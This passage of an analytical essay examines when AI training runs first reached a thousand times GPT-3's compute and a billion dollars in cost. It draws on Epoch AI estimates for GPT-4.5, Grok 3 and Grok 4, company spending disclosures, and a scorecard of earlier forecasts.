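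This comparison slightly favors the trend, because Epoch AI fitted it to data that include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A fairer test uses only data available to a forecaster in mid-2020. For models published between 2010 and June 2020, Epoch AI finds growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. At those rates, the hundredfold run would come between October 2022 and May 2024. That range is wide, but it includes Gemini Ultra's publication date and starts at least nine months after Jones's deadline.

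The same data are less informative about cost. Starting from $5 million in May 2020, the cost of a run would reach $1 billion in August 2024 if it grew 3.5 times a year, or in June 2026 if it grew 2.4 times a year. Starting from GPT-3's amortised cost of about $2 million moves those dates to mid-2025 and mid-2027. The projected date of the first billion-dollar run therefore varies by three years, depending on the growth rate and the measure of cost.

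## 2024 to 2026: the thousandfold run and the billion-dollar run

The first published model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute was probably Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The date of the first billion-dollar run depends on how cost is measured. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained in 2024, probably qualifies by the purchase price of its cluster and by its development cost. The highest public estimate up to July 2026 for the cost of one final training run was about $490 million, for Grok 4. A developer probably passed $1 billion by that measure during 2026, but the evidence is indirect.

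| Measure | First billion-dollar run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of the cluster | Probably by May 2024 (GPT-4.5), possibly in 2022 (GPT-4) | Estimated chip numbers and prices |
| Development cost | Around the end of 2024 (GPT-4.5) | Estimated cost of the final run, scaled up for experiments and staff |
| Rental cost of the final run | Probably 2026 | Trend, company spending and available hardware |
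| Amortised cost of the final run | Probably 2026 or early 2027 | The same, with a lower starting figure |

### The first thousandfold run

A thousandfold run takes at least 3.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The candidates are GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4, all released in 2025. The table also includes Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model of that spring, for comparison.

| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
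|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from test scores, about 2.2 × 10²⁶ from hardware | 200 or 700 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,460 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 480 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

Epoch AI rates its training compute estimates as high-precision for Grok 3, low-precision for GPT-4.5 and speculative for Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP.

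The figures for Grok 4 are less secure than they look. They rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls often vague. It estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. To reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, each chip would have had to average:

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (246 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

That is 57% of the H100's peak speed at the precision most developers use for training. It matches PaLM's record and is far above the one-third assumed earlier for GPT-4. xAI may have used less precise arithmetic, which runs faster on these chips. At a third of peak speed, the same chip-hours would give 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 930 times GPT-3's compute. Grok 4 crosses the thousandfold threshold if its chips averaged at least 36% of peak speed, which is likely but not certain.

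For GPT-4.5, the two methods of estimating compute disagree by more than a factor of three. Epoch AI has better evidence about the hardware than about the FLOP count, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The middle of the two ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 63,000 chips and 122 days:

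63,000 × 122 × 24 ≈ 185 million chip-hours

At a third of peak speed, this gives about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate from test scores is lower than what the smallest cluster would have done in the shortest time, so the hardware figure is more believable.

GPT-4.5 could still have been a thousandfold run if OpenAI used a cluster near the top of the range. The chance that it crossed the threshold is between one in five and one in three, assuming that the chips ran at 33% to 40% of their peak and that the uncertainty about the number of chips and the length of the run follows bell curves on a logarithmic scale. If GPT-4.5 did cross it, the first thousandfold run ended in about September 2024.

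Otherwise, Grok 3 was the first thousandfold run. If the usual 60 days passed between the end of training and publication, its run ended in December 2024, 53 months after Jones's post. Grok 3 was released only 14 months after Google announced Gemini Ultra, which was probably the first published hundredfold run.

### What the largest runs cost

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways and got $490 million both times. For the first estimate, it priced the chip-hours at $1.90 to $2.20 each, roughly what a cloud company would have charged. For the second, it estimated how long a purchased chip keeps its value, charged the run for its share of that period, and added the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

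This agreement is unusual, since rental costs have typically been about twice amortised costs. The method of Cottier and colleagues gives a lower amortised figure because it also marks down the hardware for its age. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours equal about 28,000 chip-years. Suppose each chip cost $40,000 with its share of servers and networking, and that this type of chip had been on sale for about two years and had lost nearly half its value:

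28,000 × $40,000 × 0.52 × 0.32 ≈ $190 million

Electricity adds about $40 million, for a total of $230 million. The difference from $490 million comes from accounting assumptions, not from how xAI trained the model.

GPT-4.5 probably cost somewhat less to train than Grok 4. Epoch AI uses a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour for it. The middle of that range, $2.12, gives:

185 million × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

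Combining the ranges for chips, days and price gives an 80% interval of roughly $200 million to $750 million for the rental cost. The chance that it reached $1 billion is only about 3%, because that would require a large cluster, a long run and a high price together. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also puts the cost slightly below Grok 4's, although it uses $200 million in a worked example.

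Neither company has published the cost of these runs. If Grok 3 cost as much per FLOP as Grok 4, its run cost about $450 million, and the three largest known runs of this period each cost between a third and a half of a billion dollars.

### Clusters and projects above a billion dollars

The hardware for such runs costs far more than the runs themselves. The estimate quoted earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips implies a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, the smallest cluster consistent with the evidence on GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion, and the largest $3 billion to $5 billion. GPT-4.5's training run probably began in May 2024, so by then a company was training a single model on more than a billion dollars' worth of hardware. GPT-4's cluster may have passed that mark in 2022, given the uncertainty in its estimated price.

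OpenAI owned little computing hardware in 2024 and rented from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft. It therefore needed only enough money to rent the cluster for a few months, rather than the billions of dollars the cluster's owner needed.

Colossus, the Memphis machine on which xAI trained Grok 4, clearly cost more than $1 billion by this measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates its cost at $7 billion, excluding the building and the power plant. The paper's cost estimates should be within a factor of three in 90% of cases, and even a third of $7 billion is $2.3 billion.

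Development cost is harder to date because experiments often serve several models. Cottier and colleagues found that projects used a median of 2.2 times the compute of their final runs. At that ratio, GPT-4.5's compute cost about $860 million. If research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, the whole project cost $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. With their lowest ratio, 1.2, and the lowest staff share, the total would be about $660 million.

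OpenAI's accounts suggest that the true figure is higher. The company spent around ten times as much on research compute in 2024 as on the final runs of the models it released. Some of that went to basic research and models unrelated to GPT-4.5, but a factor of 2.2, estimated from older and smaller projects, now looks low. GPT-4.5 was therefore probably the first model to cost $1 billion to develop, passing that mark between the end of its final run in September 2024 and its release in February 2025. For Grok 4, the same factor gives $1.1 billion for compute alone.

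### What Amodei said and what Anthropic's models cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has dated the billion-dollar run earlier than the outside estimates do. In a 2023 interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he said the most expensive models cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected billion-dollar models in 2024 and models costing several billion dollars, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025.

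In April 2024 Amodei told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that models then in training, due later that year or early in 2025, were "closer in cost to $1 billion", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*. He forecast that costs would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

Amodei repeated the claim that year in a podcast with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. According to ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?*, he spoke of models "in training today" that cost closer to $1 billion, and said costs would reach $10 billion and $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". The Marketing AI Institute reported that, in a later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he guessed that training runs cost around $1 billion and would cost a few billion in 2025.

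In the transcript of the April statement, which the blog neoskeptics posted as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei multiplies the number of chips by the time they run and explains that developers usually rent them by the hour. This is a rental cost, which excludes salaries and the purchase of a cluster. Cottier and colleagues instead took the statement to imply an amortised cost.

Anthropic's own models from this period cost much less. Amodei later said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had also cost a few tens of millions and used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, though future models would be much bigger (Willison 2025). Even Claude Opus 4 would have cost only about $150 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP.

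Amodei named no company in the April interview, so he may have been describing the industry. GPT-4.5 fits his timetable, since its run began in May 2024 and OpenAI released the model early in 2025. The run cost an estimated $390 million, which is 3.9 times his $100 million, and his $1 billion is 2.6 times that estimate. His phrase "closer to $1 billion" is therefore defensible if the amounts are compared by ratio, but the known evidence does not support taking it to mean that a run cost $1 billion.

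### A year's spending and a single run

By 2024 the leading developers were spending billions of dollars a year on computing. Most of this money went on things other than training, though press reports sometimes call all of it "training".

OpenAI's figures for 2024 come from documents it showed investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. Reporters found $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running finished models, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the $1 billion was half of a two-year cost, counted the full $2 billion, and arrived at $5 billion for research and development. It estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million in total, most of it for GPT-4.5.

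Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, say the other 90% paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, tests of new ideas, and models the company never released. They then repeated the analysis for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market listings in January 2026 required them to publish accounts.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
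|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

A follower might experiment less because it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Excluding that estimate lowers the share to 12%.

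The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Epoch AI interprets this as spending on all research compute, separate from another $2.7 billion for serving customers. If Anthropic spent the same share of its research compute budget on final training runs as OpenAI did, those runs cost about $390 million in total that year. Using MiniMax's share, the highest of the three, they cost $930 million. So Anthropic could have spent $4.1 billion on "training" without any single run costing even half a billion dollars.

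| Figure | Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A few tens of millions | One model | Company statement |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | One final run | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $500 million | Final runs of all released models | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | All research compute | Inferred from press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Probably all research compute | Press report |
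| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | All compute and infrastructure, including serving customers | Company accounts |

These totals could include an unreleased model. A failed billion-dollar run at OpenAI in 2024 would have taken a fifth of the year's research compute. But OpenAI has not reported one, and it would have been a strange use of money for a company that spent less than half as much on GPT-4.5.

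### Why budgets grew faster than runs

OpenAI's research compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. No earlier numbered GPT model had used less compute than its predecessor.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in training methods. Developers first pre-train a model to predict a huge body of text, then adjust it for particular uses in post-training. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason through problems step by step, which made extra post-training unusually productive. By a rough estimate, a developer using the new methods could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

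In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million. It could then spend the savings on experiments to improve the method.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more specialised training data and more time. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI chose a smaller model that it could finish sooner. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs kept growing.

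This helps explain why Amodei's timetable was too fast. In 2024 he reasoned from scaling laws that a better model would need a larger training run, but for about a year there was a cheaper way to improve models. Epoch AI expected the pause in the growth of training runs to be short, because post-training compute was growing so quickly that it would soon rival pre-training in cost, and further gains would again require larger runs. It therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

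### The evidence for 2026

Public data lag behind the models of 2026. Epoch AI's summary, which includes data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database and also updated to July 2026, puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars in amortized hardware and energy costs. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg describes the increase since GPT-4 as roughly tenfold, which implies a cost of about $400 million in 2023 prices.

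A year without a larger entry in the database is weak evidence that nobody trained a larger model, because the database can only rank runs whose compute someone could estimate. In 2023 that was possible for 44 of the 70 notable models, and the leading companies have been among the least open.

The growth of earlier runs suggests that the largest run has passed $1 billion. If the cost of the largest run grew between 2.4-fold and 3.5-fold a year after Grok 4, its rental cost would have reached $1 billion between February and May 2026. At the same growth rates, the amortised cost, which Cottier and colleagues' method puts at $230 million for Grok 4, would reach $1 billion between September 2026 and March 2027.

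There is also far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At a third of its peak speed, the whole site could repeat Grok 4's run in 25 days. At $2 per H100-hour, a run on it would cost:

700,000 × 24 × $2 ≈ $34 million a day

It would pass $1 billion after 30 days. In November 2026 *Epoch AI's Our latest work* described an even larger site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre. A developer with access to either site could do a billion-dollar run without training for unusually long. But companies also use such sites to serve customers and run experiments, so the size of the sites doesn't show that anyone did a run that large.

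Anthropic's accounts are the best disclosed evidence on spending. The company filed an S-1, the document required to sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense nearly quadrupled, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. According to the research firm Sacra, it was $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which brought the nine-month total to $18.8 billion.

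These sums include the cost of answering customers' requests. According to the press figures, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research. If that share still held, Anthropic spent $11.3 billion on research compute in the first nine months of 2026. Final runs would then have cost $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion, based on the shares of research compute that Denain and Wu found. Research's share of compute spending was probably smaller in 2026, because revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times as high as a year earlier. If it was a third, final runs would have cost $600 million to $1.4 billion.

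Anthropic released several models in that time, including Claude Fable, and the total would have to cover all of them. One billion-dollar run fits easily within the higher estimates but would use up most of the lower ones.

The website anintent, citing CNBC and SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use Colossus 1, the site where xAI had trained Grok 4. At that price, a four-week run using the whole site to train one model would cost more than $1 billion, though the payment does not show that Anthropic did such a run.

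Anthropic could easily have afforded a billion-dollar run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the company had $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. The run would have taken less than 1% of the cash. In 2020, Jones had to combine the budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft to get a total of which such a project would cost only 1%.

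This evidence makes a billion-dollar training run in 2026 more likely than not, measured by the cost of renting the hardware. It doesn't show which model or which month, and a developer that spent most of its money on experiments and serving customers could have kept its largest run below a billion dollars.

### How the dollar forecasts turned out

The table compares the forecasts with the most expensive run known to have finished by each deadline, including runs that were still secret at the time. Costs are rental costs unless otherwise noted.

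| Forecast | Deadline | Predicted cost | Estimated cost of the largest run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2023 | October 2024 | More than $1 billion | $390 million (GPT-4.5) | Wrong |
| Superforecasters' median, 2022 | End of 2024 | $35 million | $390 million to $450 million (GPT-4.5, Grok 3) | Too low by a factor of 11 to 13 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion in 2020 dollars | $400 million in 2020 dollars (Grok 4) | Too high by a factor of 2.5 |
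| Cottier, 2023 | 2025 | $380 million | $490 million (Grok 4) | Close |
| Amodei, 2024 | 2025 | Towards $5 billion or $10 billion | $490 million (Grok 4) | Too high by a factor of 10 to 20 |
| Catanzaro, 2021 | Early 2026 | $1 billion "could" be spent | $490 million (Grok 4) | Right as a possibility, unconfirmed as an event |
| Jones, 2020 | None | $1 billion for a thousandfold run | $310 million at Grok 4's price | Too high by a factor of three |

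Cotra's forecast was more accurate on compute than on cost. She expected the largest run of 2025 to use about 1,270 times GPT-3's compute, and Grok 4 used an estimated 1,600 times. She overestimated spending by a factor of 2.5 but underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy by a factor of about three, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. She had assumed a dollar would buy four times as much compute as in 2020. At Grok 4's rental cost, it bought more than 12 times as much, after adjusting for inflation. Her conservative forecast of $300 million was closer to the actual cost than her main forecast.

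Jones had attached no date to his "1000x" model, so only the price can be checked. Grok 4 cost about $85 per PFLOP/s-day, which lies between his two prices of $1,000 and $25. A run with exactly a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cost:

3.64 million × $85 ≈ $310 million

Without his rounding error, he would have forecast $3.64 billion, which is 12 times too high. His figure was too low as a price for the hardware, since Colossus cost about seven times as much.

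Catanzaro had said only that a company could spend $1 billion on one model, and OpenAI's research budget shows that companies had the money by 2024. He was also right about the direction of demand, but no run known to have finished by early 2026 had cost $1 billion. At 2021 prices, that sum would have bought about 460 times GPT-3's compute. xAI trained Grok 3 with three times that much compute for less than half the money.

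The most specific prediction came from the 2023 State of AI Report, which Benaich (2023) introduced in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023* on 12 October. The prediction, as TIME reported it, was that within a year some group would "spend more than $1B to train a single large-scale model". OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 about a month before the deadline, at well under half that cost. It is fairer to call the prediction wrong, because it describes the cost of training a model. Including experiments and salaries would probably take the project past $1 billion, but some of that money was spent after October 2024.

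The superforecasters made the largest underestimate. The top of their plausible range for the end of 2024 was $70 million, and the most expensive runs finished by then cost about six times that. Cottier, who also wrote before GPT-4 became public, used the same kind of historical data but gave more weight to what companies seemed willing to pay. His figure for 2025 was the most accurate of the dollar forecasts.
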